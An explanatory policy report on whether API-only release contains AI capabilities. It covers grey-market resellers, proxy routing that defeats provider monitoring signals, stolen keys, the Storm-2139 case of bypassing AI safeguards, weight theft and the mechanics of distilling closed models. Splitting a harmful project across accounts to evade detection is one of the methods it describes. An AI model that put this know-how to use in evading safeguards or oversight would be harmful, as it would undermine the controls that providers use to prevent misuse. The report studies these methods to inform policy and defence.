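# Whether API-Only Release Keeps AI Capabilities from Spreading

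## What an API withholds, and what it means for a capability to spread

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its abilities are stored in its weights (also called parameters), a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run, study and alter the model. Some developers publish the weights, which is called open-weight release. Others keep them on their own servers or a cloud partner's, and let customers use the model only through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to send requests to another. This is called API-only, or closed, release, and it is how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their leading models.

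Since 2019, developers and policy researchers have argued, some more strongly than others, that closed release keeps a model's capabilities from people its developer would not choose to serve. Part of this is clearly true, because customers who never receive the weights cannot republish them. But customers can share a password or train a second model on the answers, and a rival laboratory can develop the same capability independently. How well closed release contains capabilities depends on how well those routes work, which depends first on what customers receive through an API.

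### What happens in an API call

A customer opens an account and receives a key, a secret string that identifies the account. The customer's software sends the key along with a prompt. The provider's server checks the key, runs the prompt through the weights on its own chips and returns an answer. The provider charges by the token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The model writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text.

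An API provider withholds the model's weights, training data and training code. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) puts the weights of today's leading models at several terabytes. The provider also keeps a record of what each account has been doing. OpenAI's documentation on customer data describes abuse-monitoring logs that may contain prompts and responses and are kept for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs, though OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw that arrangement from particular customers while it investigates a severe risk. The provider can also cancel a customer's key, which leaves the customer with no copy of the model to run.

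An API returns text, and for some models it also returns the probabilities behind their choice of tokens. These probabilities matter because they carry more information per token than the text alone, showing which alternatives the model nearly chose. Posts on OpenAI's developer forum indicate which of its models provide them. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, while *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* includes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support the feature. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got the probabilities from those two models after switching their reasoning off. These are users' reports and not official policy, but they are consistent with each other.

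Reasoning models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before the answer, and providers guard this more closely. Anthropic's API never returns the raw trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, the customer gets either a summary written by a separate model or, by default on the company's recent models, an empty field. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full trace, which the customer's software can send back on the next turn for Anthropic's server to decrypt. The customer pays for all of the hidden tokens. On several recent models, a request meant to elicit the reasoning in the ordinary answer may be refused.

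OpenAI's practice is similar. Its *Reasoning models* says that developers are billed for reasoning tokens but cannot see them through the API, and its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see only a summary of the reasoning, "for safety". Anyone who runs gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, has the raw trace, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, also from OpenAI, explains what to do with it. So the provider chooses how much an API reveals, and that choice differs from model to model.

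### How a model acquires its abilities

An outsider's options for using collected answers depend on which stage of training the answers fit into. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and each error shifts the weights slightly. Toner describes the corpus for frontier models as running to several trillion words. The resulting model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example prompts paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate. SFT needs far less data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter post of February 2026, gives 20 billion tokens for the SFT set of the open model Olmo 3.

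Reinforcement learning follows SFT. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model repeatedly attempts a task, such as a math problem with a known answer or a coding problem with tests. An automatic check identifies the successful attempts, and training makes the choices that led to them more likely. Developers also have people or other models rank several answers, and train on those rankings.

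SFT can use example answers from any source, including another company's model, but RLVR needs attempts generated by the model being trained. Interconnects points out that generating those attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning and that another model's text cannot replace them. Someone who has collected a closed model's answers can therefore use them for SFT but still needs the computing power for RLVR.

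### Where the claim of containment comes from

Withholding a language model for fear of misuse became a public controversy in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. It explained that the company would release only a much smaller version because it feared misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI withheld the large model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

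The post conceded that other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the result. It claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction among academics in language processing, who saw nothing special in the model and suspected a bid for publicity.

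OpenAI then released the family in what it called a staged release: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full model nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) records what happened in the meantime. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided not to publish after talking with other researchers, while another group published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some discussion of misuse but very little action. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because smaller versions had already been released and described, and motivated people could replicate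 the rest. The episode is weak evidence about today's models, which students cannot rebuild on their own, but it does show that withholding was originally meant to gain time.

The argument changed with GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) sold access through its first API and gave three reasons for not publishing the model: the revenue would pay for research, few smaller firms could afford to run so large a model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse. Through the API, OpenAI could review applications before they went live and cut off those that produced harassment or spam, whereas an open release cannot be adjusted once harm appears. In a comment to a US government inquiry into open weights, OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that the same hackers would have run the models on their own hardware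 if the weights had been public. It also predicted that the frontier capabilities of the day "will eventually proliferate widely". The argument and the prediction are compatible because a company can keep control over its own copy of a model without keeping the capability rare.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described a trained model as both information that people can copy and pass on and a tool that they can use. Structured access means giving users the tool without the information needed to recreate it, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building. Shevlane argued that releasing selected pieces of the information does not achieve this, because any disclosure that is enough for good uses is also enough for bad ones. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute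 for that code online had the complete chatbot, and the rest could not run it at all. GPT-2's release does not count as structured access by this standard, because the smaller versions were weaker at all tasks, not just harmful ones, and nothing controlled what people did with them afterwards.

Shevlane distinguished use controls, which are rules on who may use a system and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding it. The most important part of his theory for containment is that use controls work only as long as reproduction controls hold, because someone who can rebuild the system can drop the rules. The case for the API as a barrier therefore depended from the beginning on copying being hard. Shevlane explicitly named the threat of a user training a new model on the outputs of the old one, and suggested query quotas as a check.

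Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divided release into six levels rather than just open and closed: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. She observed that language models, especially powerful ones from large companies, had moved towards the closed end since GPT-2. An API lets a provider track users and limit how often they make requests, but a provider that restricts access to selected users cannot fully see whether they share their credentials. She also reported that Stability AI put its image model Stable Diffusion online as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman still thought such restrictions were worthwhile because they put obstacles in the way, though she considered the concentration of power in a few companies a drawback.

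### Three things that "proliferation" can mean

People who say a capability has proliferated may mean any of three events, and an API affects each one differently.

One is unauthorised use, in which someone the developer does not serve runs the original model through a shared password, a stolen key or a reseller. This does not create a second model. A closely related case is the jailbreak, an input that a permitted customer uses to get help the model's safeguards are meant to block.

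A capability can also spread through copying, which gives somebody a model that works without the provider. They can get a complete copy by stealing the weights, or they can use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of the "teacher". Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Senate committee that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. It lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of training, but the developer must still do the rest, so a distilled student is usually a model that its developer largely built, with some of the teacher's behaviour in it.

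A rival can also build an equal model independently, with its own data, methods and chips, as the students did with GPT-2. No API setting prevents this, and the dispute is over how long it takes. If a rival does most of the work itself and distills the rest, the resulting model is hard to classify from outside.

### Five measures for comparing the routes

Delay is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in other hands. An imperfect barrier can still cause a long delay, and delay was all that OpenAI claimed in 2019. Fidelity is how much of the original's ability the recipient gets. With distillation, this varies from skill to skill; Interconnects calls the benefits "very jagged". Cost covers the money, chips and expertise the recipient needs. Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds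 of millions of dollars that, on Toner's figures, went into training.

Revocability is whether the provider can end the access after discovering it. The last measure is whether safeguards survive, and safeguards come in two layers. The first is the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, which is stored in its weights. The second is the filters, monitoring and account bans that run on the provider's servers. Anyone who runs the model outside those servers avoids the second layer and can often remove the first with further training.

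A stolen key, a distilled student and stolen weights come out differently on every one of these:

| Measure | Stolen key | Distilled student | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | None once the thief has the key | The time to collect outputs and train on them | The time to break in and copy out the file |
| Fidelity | The original, but only what the API shows of it | Partial, and uneven across skills | The original in full, raw reasoning included |
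| Cost | Small for the thief; the bill goes to the key's owner | Queries, plus a training effort of one's own | A break-in, plus the hardware to run the model |
| Revocable by the provider? | Yes, by cancelling the key | Only the supply of new outputs; the student stays | No |
| Do safeguards survive? | Yes, both layers, unless a jailbreak defeats them | Server-side ones do not; refusals depend on how the copyist trains | Server-side ones do not, and the holder can often remove the refusals |

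Stolen weights look worst in nearly every row, but they are fixed at the date of the theft. A working API key may give access to the provider's next model on the day it comes out, and a copyist who still has access can start collecting that model's outputs too.

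## How excluded users get access: resellers, false accounts and stolen keys

An API provider chooses which countries it serves. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists China, Russia and Iran among the places that cannot reach OpenAI's API directly. Anthropic's checks are stricter, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). A new customer needs a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. Since September 2025 the company has also refused any business that is more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries, wherever it operates. In April 2026 it began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

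People in blocked countries use the models anyway. WIRED reporters met academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*). The US House Select Committee on China accused China of extracting American AI capabilities through "industrial-scale fraud" (*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the committee's investigation found that American laboratories tightened access after the alleged distillation by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad.

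### One request, from Shanghai to the model and back

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai wants Claude to find a bug in her code. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes four kinds of signal that a provider might get from her request. Prompt signals are the content of the question and the answer. Identity signals include the account, the API key and the payment card. Network signals show where the request comes from and whether that fits the account's registered address. Behaviour signals, such as the volume of requests or similar wording across many accounts, build up over time. A customer who connects directly to Anthropic reveals all four, and the programmer's network address alone would be enough for Anthropic to refuse her request.

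So she buys access from a transfer station, a grey-market reseller with servers outside China. She pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and sends her requests to the station with a key it issued. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on the security of intermediaries, including lawful ones, describes how they handle a request. The intermediary checks the caller's key, picks a provider account from a pool it manages, and forwards the request with that account's credential. It then relays the answer and records the tokens used so that it can bill the customer.

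Anthropic now sees an account in somebody else's name and a server that is probably in Hong Kong or Singapore. CNAS scanned the internet for the software that most stations run and found it disproportionately in those two places. Account behaviour is also an unreliable signal, because one account may carry the work of many people. Only the prompt gets through intact, because the model needs it to answer. Whoever runs the model can therefore still read what the programmer asked, without knowing who she is.

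The station may send the request straight to the developer or through other companies first. One of these may be a commercial router such as OpenRouter, which gives its customers a single address for models from many providers. Software companies use it for ordinary reasons, to compare prices or to keep working when one provider is down. But a provider may see the router's credentials and network address instead of the customer's. The router holds the records that would link the request to the customer, and it has no obligation to share them. It also divides a customer's requests among several providers, so each sees only some of them.

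A station or a large customer can instead run its own router, using free software such as LiteLLM. The provider still sees the accounts and IP addresses that the router's operator uses, but these don't identify the operator if the accounts were bought and the servers rented. An investigator could ask OpenRouter for its records, whereas only the operator under investigation has the records of a self-hosted router.

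The request may also reach Claude through a cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all sell access to other companies' models. A request made through AWS goes to Amazon's servers, so AWS has whatever signals the intermediaries have left, while Anthropic may have few or none. AWS promises customers that it will not share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer, which matters to anyone with confidential data. CNAS also thinks that cloud companies have less reason to look for copying, since they earn money from whichever model their customers choose and sell several of the accused Chinese firms' models.

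This fragmentation matters little when one programmer is fixing one bug, but it helps someone who is collecting millions of answers. That person can query the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Azure and AWS, so each company sees only part of the campaign. CNAS found that legal uncertainty and privacy commitments slow the companies' efforts to compare what they have seen.

The answer returns by the same path, and the station can read it. Encryption protects each connection, but the station has to decrypt the programmer's request before forwarding it to the provider over a new connection. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) points out that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between the customer and the model. A station could therefore change the answer without the programmer having a reliable way to tell.

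According to CNAS, the House committee found that two major stations, CloseAI and BianXie AI, route traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, state-linked carriers that lost their US operating authority in 2021 and 2022. CNAS concludes that prompts and answers reach companies answerable to the Chinese Communist Party. The routing alone doesn't establish that the carriers can read them. A carrier can see where encrypted traffic goes, but it would need the station's cooperation or a weakness in the encryption to read the content. However, Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with the security services, so a station could come under pressure to hand over its logs.

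### Why resold access costs so little

Qian found stations charging about one yuan (roughly $0.14) for tokens that Anthropic sells for $1. She puts the usual discount at 70 to 90 percent, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports the same range.

Much of the saving comes from Anthropic's $200 Max plan, because a heavy user can consume tokens that would cost far more through the API than the plan's flat fee. A station buys a plan and divides its usage among several customers. Stations also use free trial credit, other people's unused quota, and corporate or educational discounts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, adds customer-support chatbots that answer any question, stolen credit cards, and chargebacks, in which the buyer uses a service and then has the payment reversed. Qian notes that it is hard to verify how much of the supply depends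 on stolen cards.

Providers regularly close these accounts, and the resellers plan for it. CNAS found that CloseAI, which advertises itself as the largest business of its kind in Asia, lists a "ban cost" beside its ordinary operating expenses and includes the cost of replacing closed accounts in its prices.

The market also divides the work among many participants, few of whom do more than one or two jobs. Some register accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers or payment cards, and some recruit people in low-income countries to complete identity checks in person. When a provider shuts down a station, the station's suppliers and customers remain, and Qian estimates that a replacement can be running within hours. So enforcement raises the cost of resold access, but there is little sign that it has made that access scarce.

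Nobody has measured the whole market. The most commonly cited figure comes from CNAS, which reports that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms has completed more than 50,000 transactions. That count may include many repeat purchases, and it doesn't measure how many tokens each buyer received.

Academic papers give a better idea of how common the practice is. Zhang and colleagues searched the published code behind papers from two leading conferences of 2024 and found 92 projects that used a language model through an API. Of these, 21 used at least one "shadow API", their term for an unofficial reseller that gets around a provider's regional restrictions. They then traced the resellers' web addresses through other public code and found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17 services,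 and four of the services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing. The sample covers only researchers who publish their code, so it doesn't show how common the practice is among companies or hobbyists.

This everyday use makes bulk collection harder to find, because a distiller can send its requests through the same pool of accounts that students and programmers use for code, translations and drafts. CNAS concludes that providers cannot reliably distinguish such requests from normal use. Three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, alleged in a 2026 advisory that six Chinese companies spread their requests over pools of premium accounts to stay within usage limits, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*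 adds that operators switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

Qian argues that the White House and Anthropic wrongly treat these proxy networks as something a few Chinese laboratories designed for distillation. A White House memo of April 2026, for example, referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" used for that purpose. She describes a much larger consumer market that operates in public and would exist without the laboratories. The storefronts and the academic papers support her account, but they don't rule out distillation by the laboratories, which could use a market they didn't create. If she is right, the resale market would survive even if every distiller were caught, and the next distiller could buy from it.

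The station could also be the collector, since it handles every prompt and answer. Logs of coding sessions are particularly useful because they contain real engineering problems with solutions that a person has checked. Several Chinese developers have claimed that stations offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and make their profit from the logs. Qian treats systematic harvesting and sale as unverified, although datasets of unclear origin containing Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. If stations do sell their logs, even the prompt signal is of little use against this collection, because each request comes from someone who really wanted the answer.

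### What the buyer receives and what the provider can still control

A cheap reseller may not deliver the model it advertises. Zhang and colleagues put the same medical exam questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through the official API and through three resellers. The official model answered 83.82 percent correctly, and the resold versions about 37 percent. The researchers also ran a fingerprint test, which tries to identify a model from its characteristic answers. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model they tested, 11 failed. A failure shows that something differs from the official service. The researchers treat it as evidence of substitution only when the answers match another specific model, and even then not as proof.

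Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, ran a similar comparison with 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten that charged less than the official price behaved differently from the official model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With groups this small, chance could explain the difference (p = 0.07). Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests, which can offset part of a discount. The researchers sent every request from the United States and chose English-language sites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, so their results don't show the failure rate of Chinese transfer stations.

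What resellers provide ranges from the original model to a poor imitation. Substitution is a nuisance for a programmer and a more serious problem for a distiller, who might pay for Claude's answers and train on a weaker model's. Anyone collecting answers on a large scale has good reason to test a reseller first or to control the accounts directly.

Resale lets excluded users get new models without waiting years. Wu and colleagues could buy access to two of the strongest models of 2026 from ordinary websites. Buyers do not need chips or expertise, and they often pay less than lawful customers do.

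Revocability is harder to judge, because the provider controls only the account, not the person using it. If Anthropic finds and closes the station's account, the programmer loses access to the model. She can then buy access from another station, and Anthropic has no way to recognise her.

If the station actually passes the request to the original model, both layers of safeguards remain in place, but using the station weakens any safeguard that depends on knowing who the customer is. In Qian's example, someone splits a harmful project into innocent-looking steps and sends them through different accounts, so that no account has a suspicious history.

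### What a stolen key is worth

A reseller's cheapest source of access is a stolen key. API keys sometimes end up in public places such as published code, and anyone who finds one can use it at the owner's expense until someone cancels it. Unit 42, the incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "token jacking" and reports a growing number of cases with very large losses. Losses can grow quickly because many AI accounts let usage grow without limit by default. The provider bills the key's owner, so it may earn money from the theft unless it waives the charge.

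Liu and colleagues exposed one of their own keys to see what would happen to it. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site that summarised the study, strangers used the OpenAI key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. Decoys with weaker protection drew 2 billion billed tokens. The single key produced only a two-hundredth of the tokens in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, and most of a thief's tokens would be spread across whatever tasks the thief's customers had. A leaked key is therefore valuable to a reseller, but a distiller would need many keys, or one with a very high limit and an owner who rarely checks its usage.

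The best-documented case of stolen credentials involves Storm-2139, Microsoft's name for a network it sued in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The suit, unsealed in January 2025, at first listed the defendants only as John Does. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of them: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* mentions two more members, in Illinois and Florida, whose names Microsoft withheld.

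Microsoft alleges that the group collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own Azure OpenAI Service. The members then allegedly bypassed the services' safeguards and resold the access. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that buyers also received detailed instructions for producing sexual images, including images of celebrities who had not consented. Unlike the buyers of cheap coding help in China, these customers were paying for a model without its restrictions, and because the accounts were stolen, what they made was linked to somebody else's name.

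An early court order let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. The civil case was still open when Microsoft named the defendants, and when CNAS discussed it in June 2026, it cited the complaint but no final judgment. CNAS uses the case to illustrate the limits of enforcement, since the four named defendants lived in four jurisdictions and operators like them can start again under a new name. But Microsoft could cut off the compromised accounts without waiting for a court, because the models had never left its servers.

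### How stolen weights differ

A developer would lose that power if its weights were stolen, because the thief would run the model on private hardware. The thief could also publish the weights, making the closed model open-weight without the developer's consent. The Stable Diffusion leak came close to this.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard early study of weight theft, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the data centre. It also proposes five levels of security, ranging from one that would stop amateurs to one that would withstand most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. According to the report, protection against such states would take considerable further investment.

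CNAS reported in June 2026 that American companies had invested heavily in protecting their weights, through cybersecurity and programmes against insider threats, and that distillation gets around those defences because it does not require access to the weights. CNAS did not test whether the defences would hold. The two press reports on the three agencies' advisory describe false accounts, proxies and manipulated prompts, but neither mentions stolen weights. One plausible reason is that buying outputs is easier and less risky than breaking into a laboratory. But an intelligence service that had copied a model would have strong reasons to keep it secret, so the lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that nobody has succeeded.

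## How a model's outputs train another model

A buyer who gets past a provider's account checks receives text. To get a capable model of their own, the buyer has to train one on that text. This technique is based on a method that developers invented to shrink their own models.

### From full probabilities to sampled text

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a way to train a small network with the aim of matching a large one's accuracy. The small network learns to reproduce the large network's probabilities for every class, which the paper calls soft targets. The probabilities given to wrong classes contain useful information that a plain label leaves out. For example, a network that classifies pictures may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of it being a carrot.

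"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the probabilities the large network gave each possible digit, it made 74. In another run, the smaller network's training images included no 3s. It still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set after its overall tendency to answer "3" was raised. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

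In a language model the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, averaged over all positions in the text:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary and is zero only when the two distributions match. Hinton and colleagues also divided the scores used to compute the probabilities by a number called the temperature. This evens out the distribution, so the small probabilities have more influence on training.

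When an API returns only text, the student instead trains to minimize −ln q for each token the teacher generated, where q is the probability the student assigns to that token. This cross-entropy loss is the ordinary objective of supervised fine-tuning.

A toy example shows what the copyist loses. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "hot", "cold" and "salty". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is:

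0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.0851

At a temperature of 1, a training step pushes the student's score for each token up or down in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. When the student trains on the teacher's full distribution, the targets are the teacher's probabilities. When it trains on sampled text, the target is 1 for the token that appears in the text and 0 for all others.

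| What the student trains on | Push on "hot" | Push on "cold" | Push on "salty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full distribution | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| The sampled token "hot" (7 times in 10) | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| The sampled token "cold" (2 times in 10) | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| The sampled token "salty" (1 time in 10) | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

The full distribution gives the right correction immediately, including that the teacher assigns "cold" twice the probability of "salty". A single sampled token contains no information about the alternatives. Three times in ten, training on that token lowers the student's probability for "hot", which is already too low.

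The errors cancel out over many samples, because the weighted average of the last three rows equals the first. For "hot", that is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. A copyist can therefore reach the same result, but only with a lot of text. Estimating the teacher's 0.7 with a standard error of five percentage points would take 84 samples of this one word.

Text has a practical advantage because a developer can train any model on any other model's answers. Matching probabilities token by token, by contrast, often requires both models to share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

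### Four jobs for a teacher

The most direct way to use a teacher is to have it write training examples. These are used for SFT and sometimes for midtraining, a stage between pre-training and SFT that concentrates on selected high-quality data. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter and worked on Olmo 3, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that an SFT set usually has around a million prompts. He thinks finding good prompts is now often the hardest part.

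A student trained this way also imitates incidental features of the text, such as statements naming the teacher's developer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes removing examples that mentioned other developers before training.

A teacher can also supply reasoning traces, which are used in the same two stages. If the student gets only the final answer "42", it has one or two tokens to learn from and no indication of the method. A trace may contain thousands of tokens, mostly spelling out small steps that the student can learn to predict. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) credits models with visible traces, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, with making it possible to train small reasoning models by distillation. Lambert thinks it is very hard to train on a model's answers without the reasoning, which most closed providers now hide or summarise.

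When a closed model only cleans training data, the student never imitates its prose, so the student's writing would give little sign that a closed model had helped. Guha and colleagues had far more practice questions than they could use. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rate the difficulty of the coding questions and kept the hardest. For math and science, they kept the questions that drew the longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini. Compared with choosing questions at random, the best filters improved average scores by about 6 points for code and 4 for math. Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write test cases, which they used to discard faulty programs written by QwQ. Both projects used the cleaned data for SFT, though developers can clean data for any stage.

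The remaining job is grading the student's attempts for preference training and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check whether a chat reply is good, so the developers also used scores from a language model. Lambert doubts that Chinese laboratories use the strongest closed models for this, because graders are "messy", in his word, and reinforcement learning produces so many attempts that having a top model read them would cost too much.

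### Why the student still has to practise

None of these jobs replaces the student's own attempts in RLVR. Suppose a student tries a math problem eight times and gets it right twice. With 1 point for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and, with changes, Olmo 3, subtracts that average from each attempt's points, giving correct attempts +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25 before scaling. These scores determine how strongly training encourages or discourages the choices made in each attempt.

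The student has to generate the attempts because the comparison is between choices it makes itself. Its failed attempts contain its characteristic mistakes, which are missing from a teacher's error-free solution.

A teacher can still help at the start. If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the student learns nothing from the problem. Some SFT on a teacher's solutions may get the student to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then continue the training. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A follower could collect a frontier model's answers to similar problems for a first round of SFT, though he stresses that most of the work would come afterwards.

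DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning can also start from a strong base model without worked examples. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a 671-billion-parameter base model. The only rewards came from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of readable examples and then alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

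In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answer, and the teacher model gives its probability for every token of it. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) explains that a student trained only on the teacher's text has to continue from its own text once people use it, and that on-policy training reduces this mismatch. *MOPD-Router* (2026) reports that the developers of several models, including DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5, trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics or coding, then used on-policy distillation to combine their skills in one student.

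In one form of distillation, the teacher model scores text that the student wrote. This offers little to someone copying a closed model, because an API that returns only the model's own text cannot provide those scores. The teachers are usually the developer's own models, and *MOPD* (2026) found that training was stable only when teacher and student had the same origin. So a report that a developer used distillation doesn't by itself show that the developer copied a competitor.

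### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

Early attempts to copy a closed model looked more successful than they were. In the spring of 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly equalled it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They took most of this output from conversations that users had posted online, so they did not have to query the API for it.

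About 70 crowd workers compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They rated around 70 percent of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower.

The students had learned ChatGPT's style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the unmodified base model also gave a list 13 percent of the time, the most heavily trained student 81 percent, and ChatGPT, when asked again, 83 percent. The students also copied ChatGPT's confident tone, which crowd workers without specialist knowledge easily mistook for accuracy.

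Imitation worked much better on a narrow target. The researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge. The 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 on that test, and ChatGPT scored 31. Training the base model on the broad collection of conversations lowered its score to 15, while training it on the targeted questions and answers raised its score to 27, closing almost two thirds of the gap with ChatGPT.

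The student models also learned some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text than the base models. A trained tendency to refuse can therefore pass to a student model if the developer leaves the refusals in the training data.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it learned there. They advised developers of open models to build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

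### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 produced much stronger results. The company used about 800,000 examples, each with a question, a reasoning trace and an answer, to fine-tune smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families. These students had no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores of the Qwen students on AIME and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science:

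| Model | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 33.8% |

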